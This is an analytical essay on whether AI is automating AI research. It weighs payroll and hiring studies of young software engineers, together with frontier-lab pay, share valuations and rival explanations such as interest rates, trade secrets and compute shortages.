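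Labs also pay for the value of the work rather than the time AI saves. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, the median respondent said AI tripled their speed but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. This may be partly because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Even the lower figures are probably too high, since METR checked two claims of at least a tenfold gain against public work and found both exaggerated.

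### Whether junior or senior researchers gain more

None of these studies randomly assigned access to AI among junior and senior AI researchers to see who benefited more, so the evidence is indirect. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to "raise the floor", helping the weakest most. TasteVal suggests how this could work. Suppose a junior is half as efficient at choosing experiments as the best expert, and a star is three times as efficient as that expert, making the star six times as efficient as the junior. If both can use an AI that is 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, the junior can follow its advice, and the star's advantage shrinks to 1.3 times. Labs would probably then pay a much smaller premium for the star's skill at designing experiments.

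But the junior also has to recognise when the AI is wrong. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result, and Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. If only experienced people can reliably catch the AI's mistakes, AI makes them more valuable and gives a lab little reason to hire someone who would mainly have written code. That would fit the fall in the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires.

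However, seniority doesn't protect people whose work follows a known procedure. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol choose the training settings and chips for post-training a smaller model, then start the run and check it. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this.

Experience with AI may matter more than years in the profession. In METR's survey, people who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains. Respondents averaged 12 years of programming but only seven months with AI agents, so a junior could match their experience with agents within a year. Job titles and age may therefore be poor guides to whose pay will rise. Matt Deitke, for example, was 24 when he accepted one of Meta's largest offers.

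## Payroll evidence on young software engineers

If AI can replace junior researchers, it should replace junior software engineers first, because they do the part of the work that AI does best. There are also so many of them that payroll records can show changes too small to detect at a single lab.

A beginner at a software company mostly turns other people's specifications into code, fixes bugs and writes tests. Much of this work relies on knowledge found in textbooks and documentation, and a computer can check whether the result works. On SWE-Bench, a standard set of programming problems, AI systems solved 4.4% in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024.

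The number of young developers at a company can also fall without layoffs if hiring slows. Suppose a company employs 100 developers aged 22 to 25, evenly spread by age. Each year about 25 of them turn 26 and another 15 quit, so the company has to hire 40 people to keep the group at 100. If it hires only 30, the group shrinks by 10% in a year. Older age groups shrink more slowly because birthdays also bring people into them. Any slowdown in hiring therefore appears first among the young, whether or not AI caused it.

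### The Stanford studies

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford economists that first appeared in August 2025. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. The main sample covers full-time staff at companies that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, or 3.5 to 5 million people a month. In the November 2025 version, 250,000 to 350,000 of them were aged 22 to 25. By comparison, the US government's monthly household survey reaches about 50,000 workers of all ages.

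The payroll study sorts occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI, using ratings from an earlier study in which GPT-4 judged how susceptible each task in a government database of occupations was to language models. The most exposed fifth includes software developers, customer service representatives and accountants, but also chief executives, so a high rating doesn't mean that a job is about to disappear.

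| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | Up about 6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | Up about 4% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | Up about 10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | Up about 10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | Down about 11% |

For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if their employment had grown as fast as that of their less exposed peers. The study's headline figure is 19% because 89 is 19% below 110.

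By September 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers kept growing. Excluding all computer occupations barely changes the result, so the pattern isn't specific to software.

The headline figure has risen from 13% to 16% to 19%, but the first two figures were calculated differently, so the increase exaggerates how fast the gap grew. By the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

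The gap arose because employers cut hiring more in exposed jobs than in others. Young people have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022 in both exposed and other jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude in each occupation. Employment of young workers fell most where people mainly handed whole tasks to the AI. There was no such fall where people mainly used it to improve or check their own work, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI substitutes for junior staff and complements experienced staff, though it shows only that these patterns of AI use and employment occurred in the same occupations.

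### Comparing jobs within the same company

An employment gap between occupations can appear even if no company treats them differently. Suppose a software company has 90 young workers in jobs exposed to AI and 10 in other jobs, and a warehouse chain has the reverse. High interest rates make the software company cut both groups by 20%, while the warehouse chain expands both by 10%. Across the two companies, exposed jobs fall from 100 to 83 and other jobs rise from 100 to 107. Exposed employment is 22% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs, though neither company has replaced anyone with AI.

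Brynjolfsson and colleagues remove this effect by comparing exposed and less exposed young workers at the same company in the same month. In the example, the within-firm gap is zero. In the real data for June 2026, employment relative to the least exposed fifth is about 7% lower in the most exposed fifth and about 11% lower in the second most exposed. Without the within-firm comparison, the gaps are 19 and 16 percentage points. The samples differ, but a large part of the headline gap seems to come from which companies are growing.

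The within-firm result has also become less certain. In August 2025, the estimate for the most exposed fifth of jobs was a fall of roughly 11%. With the same restrictions on which companies to include, the updated data give a fall of about 5%, which is consistent with no effect. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held up better. If AI is the cause, it is odd that the most exposed jobs don't show the larger fall.

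The size of the estimated fall in employment also depends on how missing job titles are handled. ADP has no title for about 30% of workers, and the new version fills many of these gaps with the same person's title from another date. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls by 12% with these titles filled in and by 8% without them.

ADP's clients also aren't typical of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The ADP figures are therefore more credible for software than for the whole economy.

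### What happened to pay

Salaries changed much less than employment. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for older recruits rose faster in exposed jobs, as one would expect if AI made experience more valuable, but only slightly.

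Young software developers are a slight exception. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, their pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers, though the difference later shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have stopped hiring their lowest-paid recruits, which would increase average pay even if nobody got a raise. Fewer young people may also have wanted the jobs, as happened with teamsters before the motor truck.

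Flat pay could mean that two effects cancelled out, or that employers dislike cutting salaries and adjust hiring first. The payroll records also leave out bonuses and shares. This omission matters little for a typical 23-year-old developer, but at a frontier lab the same records would have missed almost all of the 2025 pay boom.

### Companies that adopted AI

The Stanford data don't show which companies use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, try to identify them from job adverts. They count a company as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Their data come from LinkedIn profiles and job adverts and cover roughly 281,000 American companies, of which 10,433 had placed such an advert by March 2025.

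Junior employment at adopters and other companies followed similar trends from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, by about 9% relative to the others after six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in trend. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same company, which removes anything that affects both groups equally, gave a similar result. The analysis also allowed for trends that affected juniors throughout an industry.

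As in the payroll data, the decline came mainly from slower hiring. Adopters also advertised fewer junior jobs, so a shortage of applicants probably doesn't explain the decline. Tasks that AI could do became less common in their remaining junior adverts.

The decline started in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have automated much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, which is the argument for waiting described earlier. They can't test this directly, and they note that the decline could prove temporary if managers expected too much of AI.

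The method misses companies whose staff use AI without an official project, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. Adopters also tend to be larger, and they may have differed in other ways that began to matter in 2023. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how many junior jobs the country lost, because other companies may have hired the people the adopters didn't.

### France, Canada and Denmark

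French data show a similar fall in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Junior hiring in office jobs fell 28%, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026).

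Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at companies that used AI intensively did not clearly differ from that at other companies. Counting only permanent contracts may overstate the change, since an employer unsure how long it will need someone could offer a temporary contract instead.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that they faced a more general problem. In the Stanford study, by contrast, young people's employment grew in less exposed jobs. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had minimal effects on the earnings and hours of people in entry-level jobs.

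These findings don't rule out a substantial effect on software developers, who are a small part of any national workforce. But if AI tools alone were enough to stop companies hiring juniors, the effects of similar tools should have varied less between countries. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a review by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concluded that studies couldn't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, partly because few companies had adopted it.

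### Explanations other than AI

The decline in American software developer employment began before AI could do much programming. ADP Research reported that the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The best AI systems in 2023 had solved only a small fraction of SWE-Bench, so they can't have replaced many developers.

Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, dispute the Stanford interpretation and point to interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make long projects more expensive to finance, including many software projects. Google sells AI and has an interest in AI not being blamed for lost jobs, but the timing does fit their argument.

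Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the gap by only 0.1 percentage points, and that the gap kept growing after rates peaked. The second point is stronger because the sensitivity measure used for the first relies on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how rates affect software jobs.

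The end of pandemic over-hiring explains only part of the fall. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that decline had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment in exposed jobs below its 2018–2019 level. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues said that exposure didn't meaningfully predict young people's employment before language models were widely used, but they now acknowledge that it did to some extent.

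An American tax change makes it especially hard to draw conclusions about software engineers. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they exclude computer occupations and technology companies. This defends their general conclusion well, but not a conclusion about software engineers, because it excludes the workers the tax change affected most. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, so if tax was the main cause, hiring of young developers should have started to recover.

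The effects of remote work and AI on hiring are also hard to separate, since many jobs that people can do from home are easy for AI to do. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on the ADP data, they found an effect of AI exposure but not of remote work. Lambert and Schindler used LinkedIn data from the same supplier as Hosseini and Lichtinger, so remote work may also explain some of the effect in that study.

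The within-firm comparison deals with some of these explanations better than others.

| Explanation | What the within-firm comparison removes | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Cuts across a whole company | Cuts aimed at long software projects |
| Pandemic over-hiring | Over-hiring in every kind of job | Over-hiring of developers in particular |
| Tax on software development | The effect of a higher tax bill on the company's whole budget | The higher cost of developers relative to other staff |
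| Remote work | Company-wide policies that affect all jobs equally | Greater difficulty training beginners in jobs done from home |
| Changes in graduates' skills | Little | Most of the effect, since exposed jobs employ more graduates |

The last explanation weakens the Stanford result most. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from about 18 to 9 points. Pandemic schooling may have left graduates less prepared, but the adjustment could also hide a real effect of AI, which is especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. AI could therefore account for anywhere from very little to most of the gap. Most likely, interest rates, tax and over-hiring started the decline for software engineers and AI helped to prolong it.

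### What it implies for AI labs

If AI did prolong the decline, then either it can already do some of the work that companies used to give beginners, or managers expect it to. AI labs get the same tools earlier and have more staff who know how to use them, so they should need even fewer people to write code to someone else's specification. Lower demand for these people at labs would be evidence for the first stage of AI research automation.

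The payroll data is not evidence that AI can choose experiments or judge results, because the young engineers it covers mostly do neither. Many researchers are still finishing doctorates at 25. Among people aged 26 to 30, the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI is only about 5 points and is consistent with no effect.

Demand also differs. A bank may need only a fixed amount of software, whereas labs want much more research than they can currently do. Even a large fall in junior hiring at ordinary companies wouldn't imply that a lab was about to shrink.

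Anthropic's junior hiring rate has fallen, as other companies' has, but apparently by much more. By the rough estimate given earlier, its junior hires per employee fell by about two-thirds. At the companies Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, junior employment fell 9% in six quarters. If 40% of juniors leave the group each year, as in the earlier example, a drop of about 15% in junior hiring would be enough to cause that. This rough comparison suggests that the general weakness in junior hiring doesn't fully explain Anthropic's decline.

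No other frontier lab has published a comparable breakdown, so the other labs' job adverts are the best available substitute. The payroll data can't provide one because ADP removes company names and the main sample excludes any lab founded after January 2021.

Labs may also hire from a group that AI has affected less. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors from mid-ranked universities had the largest declines, and those from the most prestigious universities had smaller ones. The pay of Chinese interns shows that labs compete for exceptional graduates, so labs could keep recruiting a few beginners long after ordinary software companies had mostly stopped.

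The decline started early, which makes it less useful as a warning. If managers stopped hiring in 2023 because they foresaw better AI, junior hiring fell two or three years before AI wrote most of the code at Google and Anthropic. But outsiders in 2023 couldn't have known whether managers were anticipating better AI or responding to higher interest rates. Comparing labs with ordinary software companies would help, because both face similar interest rates and tax rules. If junior hiring fell sharply at several labs but held steady at ordinary companies, that would be much better evidence of research automation than a fall at both.

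## Other explanations for high pay and slow hiring

Comparing labs with ordinary software companies helps rule out interest rates and tax rules as explanations, but not factors specific to the labs, such as their soaring valuations and their competition for people who know rival labs' secrets. These factors could raise researchers' pay or slow hiring even if AI did none of the research. Most of them would also have effects that automation wouldn't, so outsiders can partly test for them.

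### A grant of shares that grew fivefold

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced a new funding round. A researcher's stake worth $1 million at the first valuation would be worth about $5.3 million at the second (965/183 = 5.27), even if nobody had become more productive.

The researcher would actually have gained less, because Anthropic issued new shares in between, which made each old share a smaller part of the company. *Anthropic stock*, a page from Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares, gives the price per share in each funding round. The last row of the table is the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) set the IPO price at $83 per share, and Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives the resulting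 valuation as $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had split each share into ten in September, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), so $83 equals $830 per old share.

| Date | Valuation | Price of one old share | Value of a $1 million grant from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $56.09 | – |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $140.97 | $1.0 million |
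| February 2026 | $380 billion | $259.14 | $1.8 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $589.01 | $4.2 million |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $830 | $5.9 million |

A colleague who received $1 million of shares in March 2025 would have had $14.8 million by the IPO. Of two equally good researchers who joined six months apart, one could therefore have 2.5 times the wealth of the other. These figures are approximate because employees usually get common shares, which private companies tend to value below the preferred shares they sell to investors.

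### What the accounts record and what employees receive

A company normally spreads the recorded value of a grant over the vesting period. If the $1 million grant vests evenly over four years, the company records $250,000 a year whatever happens to the share price. At the IPO price, the first year's shares are worth about $1.5 million, though income tax in California can take around half. The remaining shares, worth $4.4 million, haven't vested.

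The accounts therefore understate how much existing staff gained. A new recruit given the same number of shares at the IPO would have a recorded cost nearly six times as high.

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly had a combined windfall of $232 billion, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates an average of $43.9 million per employee, but warns that this figure doesn't describe what any employee holds. About 37% of the total is share units that hadn't vested. The rest is options, which let employees buy shares at an average of $2.91. Exercising them all would cost about $5.2 billion, and tax would take more. The low average price suggests that many of the options date from Anthropic's early years, so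 early staff probably hold much more than the average.

If rising valuations explain the pay boom, cash pay should hardly change, and salespeople with shares should gain as much as researchers. Anthropic's accounts fit the first prediction reasonably well. Its total cash pay rose by $510 million between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while headcount grew 2.5- to 2.9-fold. If cash made up between half and 63% of the roughly $540 million it spent on personnel in early 2025, cash pay per employee didn't rise. Its share price rose 4.6-fold from March 2025 to February 2026, more than enough to account for a doubling of the recorded cost per employee. Valuations explain Meta's 2025 offers less well, because those offers included large cash bonuses.

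### Plentiful money and one buyer in a hurry

Labs may also pay more because they have the money. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That would cover its personnel costs for about 20 years at the early 2026 rate, even if it paid everyone entirely in cash. In China, Wallstreetcn reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had raised large sums and that two other model developers had gone public, which gave them more to spend on staff.

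If money is the cause of high pay, pay should fall when money runs short, however capable AI becomes. Ning expects this to happen faster if several warning signs appear in the same quarter, including falling capital spending, persistently negative free cash flow and slower borrowing. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying its running costs and investing in equipment. Meta (2025) reported free cash flow of $10.62 billion for the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was minus $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

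Meta's research hiring hasn't followed its cash flow closely, though. It paused hiring in its AI division during the first of those quarters, when it had plenty of cash, and recruited Luke Metz during the second. Top researchers are also too few to make much difference to its budget, and a company in need of cash would save far more by delaying a data centre. If Meta had hired 50 people at $50 million a year each, their pay would come to $625 million a quarter. That is 3% of the $20.9 billion by which its quarterly costs and expenses rose over the year, according to Meta (2026).

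Meta's hurry to catch up explains the highest offers better than its wealth does. It hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers before it paused hiring, according to CFO Dive. Newsday (2025) reported Meta's warning that pay would be the second-largest contributor to its rising expenses in 2026, partly because it would be paying those recruits for a full year. If one company caused the boom, the largest offers should have become rarer once it had filled its team. This fits the fact that no reported offer in 2026 has matched the one Andrew Tulloch refused.

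Hiring by one American company can't easily explain the doubling of the minimum pay an ordinary Chinese researcher would accept. China had its own bidding war, in which Tencent joined ByteDance as a major bidder. Rivals' raises may also remain after the company that prompted them stops bidding, because employers seldom cut pay they have raised to keep staff.

### Paying for what a recruit already knows

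Epoch AI points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a "recipe", which includes a model's size, the mix of training data and many small tricks.

Suppose ten methods look equally promising, only one works, and each costs $10 million to test. A lab that tested them one at a time would spend $55 million on average to find it. Hiring someone who already knew which one worked would cut that to $10 million, saving $45 million. A second recruit from the same team would save nothing more. American law forbids companies to use a rival's trade secrets, but these are hard to separate from ordinary experience. Wallstreetcn reports that some candidates reveal their team's methods as early as the job interview.

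If labs are paying for secrets, they should offer more to a rival's staff than to equally able people already on their own teams, and the premium should shrink as the knowledge goes out of date. There is some evidence for the first prediction, since one large Chinese company was recruiting from ByteDance's data teams position by position and offering to double people's pay. Secrets don't explain why companies pay so much for interns, who have had little chance to learn any.

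Experienced people can also keep a lab from wasting compute. Ning cites headhunters who say that training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, and adds that a run that crashes and has to restart can waste a large sum within days. Reducing the risk of losing a $1 billion run from 10% to 8% is worth $20 million to the lab. If this is why pay is high, pay should rise with the size of training runs rather than with AI's share of the work. Compute spending and the average cost of an employee both rose at Anthropic, but almost everything else there rose too, so this is weak evidence for the explanation.

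Few people can do this job, because people learn it by leading a large training run, and only a few companies have enough chips for one. When ByteDance began systematically recruiting core researchers in 2024, its list had only a few hundred names. Scarcity partly overlaps with automation as an explanation, since AI can make good judgement more valuable only while such judgement remains scarce. But the timing suggests that scarcity alone can push pay very high. In late 2024, when Google attributed only about a quarter of its new code to AI, ByteDance hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba for a salary on the order of 10 million yuan a year.

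### Outside offers and the freedom to leave

Labs also compete for researchers with trading firms, which use machine learning to predict prices. New machine-learning PhDs can earn $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year at such firms, and some earn $800,000, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* (2026). Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI, while former Google DeepMind scientists have joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities.

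Trading firms' offers could explain much of an ordinary frontier-lab researcher's pay of roughly $1 million, but very little of a star's $30 million. These offers should raise pay for the best beginners, whereas AI that did beginners' work should lower it. If trading firms' offers determine starting pay at labs, that pay should rise and fall with trading profits.

For a star researcher, the more serious alternative is starting a company. Wallstreetcn describes Chinese investors who approach researchers while they still have jobs, then help them find colleagues and their first funding. Liu Yu, a former research director at the AI company SenseTime, attracted so many investors that he turned most of them away. A founder who kept a fifth of a start-up valued at $500 million would have $100 million on paper, so a lab might need to offer a similar amount. If this explains star pay, the largest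 packages should shrink when investors stop funding new labs.

California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, which makes it easy for researchers there to accept these offers. Such agreements reportedly kept some Google DeepMind researchers from joining rivals, but labs in California have to keep people by paying them well. Still, a rule from 1872 can't explain why pay jumped in 2025. At most, it let higher demand raise salaries faster. Pay also rose sharply in China, where employers can impose non-competes of up to two years.

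### Why a lab might hire slowly without automation

A lab short of chips can gain almost nothing from extra researchers, as in Epoch AI's example of a lab that can run only ten large experiments at once. If a lab slows hiring for this reason, hiring should pick up again when new chips arrive. But a shortage doesn't always stop hiring. Anthropic was short enough of compute to pay extra for short-term capacity in 2026, yet its research staff grew by about 150% in the year to August.

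Managers' limited time could also slow hiring. Epoch AI mentions that coordinating more researchers is difficult when a lab is in a hurry. A team of 10 has 45 possible pairs of colleagues and a team of 20 has 190, though good organisation can keep most pairs from needing to talk. Meta's hiring pause fits this explanation, since it followed rapid recruitment and the company called it organisational planning.

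The same problem could account for part of the fall in Anthropic's junior hiring. By the figures Ning cites, the company's researchers had been there for a median of 0.8 years but had 12 to 16 years of experience on average. Nearly three-quarters had arrived within a year, so relatively few knew how the lab worked. A lab in that position would prefer recruits who needed little training, even if its AI couldn't write code. To the extent that this caused the fall, junior hiring should recover once growth slows, whereas automation would keep it low.

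Visa costs can have a similar effect. In September 2025, the US government announced a $100,000 fee for many new applications for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. The fee is about a tenth of a typical frontier-lab researcher's annual pay but two-thirds of a $150,000 starting salary, so it would discourage junior hiring more, though only of people who need a visa. It can't explain the decline in young developers' jobs that began in late 2022, or the similar decline in junior hiring in France.

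Labs may also keep teams small to protect secrets, since every extra employee could take them to a rival. Labs do accept some delays for security. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft had delayed frontier training by more than a month, according to EconoTimes. If secrecy were limiting recruitment, hiring should slow most on the teams with the most valuable knowledge, for senior and junior people alike. Labs could also stop advertising jobs but keep recruiting privately.

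A company preparing to sell shares may cut costs to make its profits look better. Anthropic apparently didn't limit hiring for this reason, since its headcount more than doubled in the year before it filed its prospectus. OpenAI is harder to judge because it has postponed its IPO until 2027. If its hiring slows before then, the aim could be to impress investors, in which case hiring should recover after the IPO.

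An IPO can also change how a company pays people. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin excludes stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions. Sacra reports that this margin was 15% in the third quarter of 2026, although the company had an operating loss. Paying staff in shares instead of cash improves the adjusted figure, which gives a lab a reason unrelated to automation to favour shares.

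### How much one pay report should change a forecast

Because so many explanations predict high pay, a report of another enormous package is weak evidence for any of them. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if AI does most of the research)/(chance of the report if it doesn't)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AI does most of a lab's research, which is odds of 0.25. A newspaper then reports that the lab has offered someone $100 million. The outsider assumes the chance of such a report this year was 60% if AI does most of the research and 40% if it doesn't, since valuations, rivals or trade secrets could also have led to the offer. The odds become 0.25 × 60/40 = 0.375, or a probability of about 27%.

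Five such reports would raise the probability to 65% if they were independent, but five offers from the same bidding war are mostly the same piece of evidence. If each report after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.05, the probability is 31%.

A rarer pattern could be much more informative, depending mostly on how much less likely it would be without automation. Suppose senior researchers' cash pay rises after the lab's valuation has fallen, while junior hiring stays low despite a large delivery of chips. If this pattern has a 30% chance of occurring with automation and a 3% chance without it, seeing it would raise the probability of automation from 20% to 71%. All these percentages are assumptions, and someone who started at 5% would reach only 34%.

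### Tests that could separate the explanations

The second column describes a stage when AI does much of the execution but people still make the important decisions. If AI took over those decisions too, senior pay should eventually fall.

| Test | What automation predicts | What a rival explanation predicts | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pay compared with shares | Senior researchers' cash pay rises too | Valuations: only the value of shares rises | Shares account for most of the rise at Anthropic |
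| Junior pay compared with senior pay | Senior pay rises while junior pay stagnates or falls | Outside offers: pay for the best beginners rises too | Both rose in China for people companies wanted most; little American data |
| Pay compared with the compute budget | Senior pay can rise even if training runs stay the same size | Failed runs: pay rises only as runs get bigger | Both rose at Anthropic, so the explanations are hard to separate |
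| Pay after a fall in valuations | Labs replace what senior researchers lose | Valuations: packages shrink | Not yet tested |
| A rival's staff compared with equally able internal staff | Similar pay | Trade secrets: a premium that fades | Only anecdotes |
| Junior hiring after new chips arrive | Stays low | Compute shortage: recovers | Not yet tested |
| Junior hiring after growth slows | Stays low | Management limits: recovers | Not yet tested at Anthropic |
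| Junior recruits who need visas compared with others | Both groups shrink | Visa costs: only the first group shrinks | No breakdown by lab |
| Hiring after an IPO | Junior hiring stays low | Cost-cutting: recovers across the company | Too early for Anthropic; OpenAI has postponed its IPO |

Outsiders can already partly compare junior and senior pay, because California requires most employers to include a salary range in job adverts. The ranges leave out shares, so they understate total pay, but this helps separate cash pay from the effect of company valuations.

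The valuation test may be possible soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO valued it below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had reduced its own target to $1.25 trillion. Neither is the kind of fall required for the test, since Anthropic's IPO price was still well above what investors had paid in May. Suppose a researcher had received 10,000 shares at $83, worth $830,000, and the price fell to $50. The lab would have to add 6,600 shares to restore the original value. If it did this for senior researchers but not for juniors or salespeople, valuations alone couldn't explain the senior researchers' pay, although competition from a rival still could.
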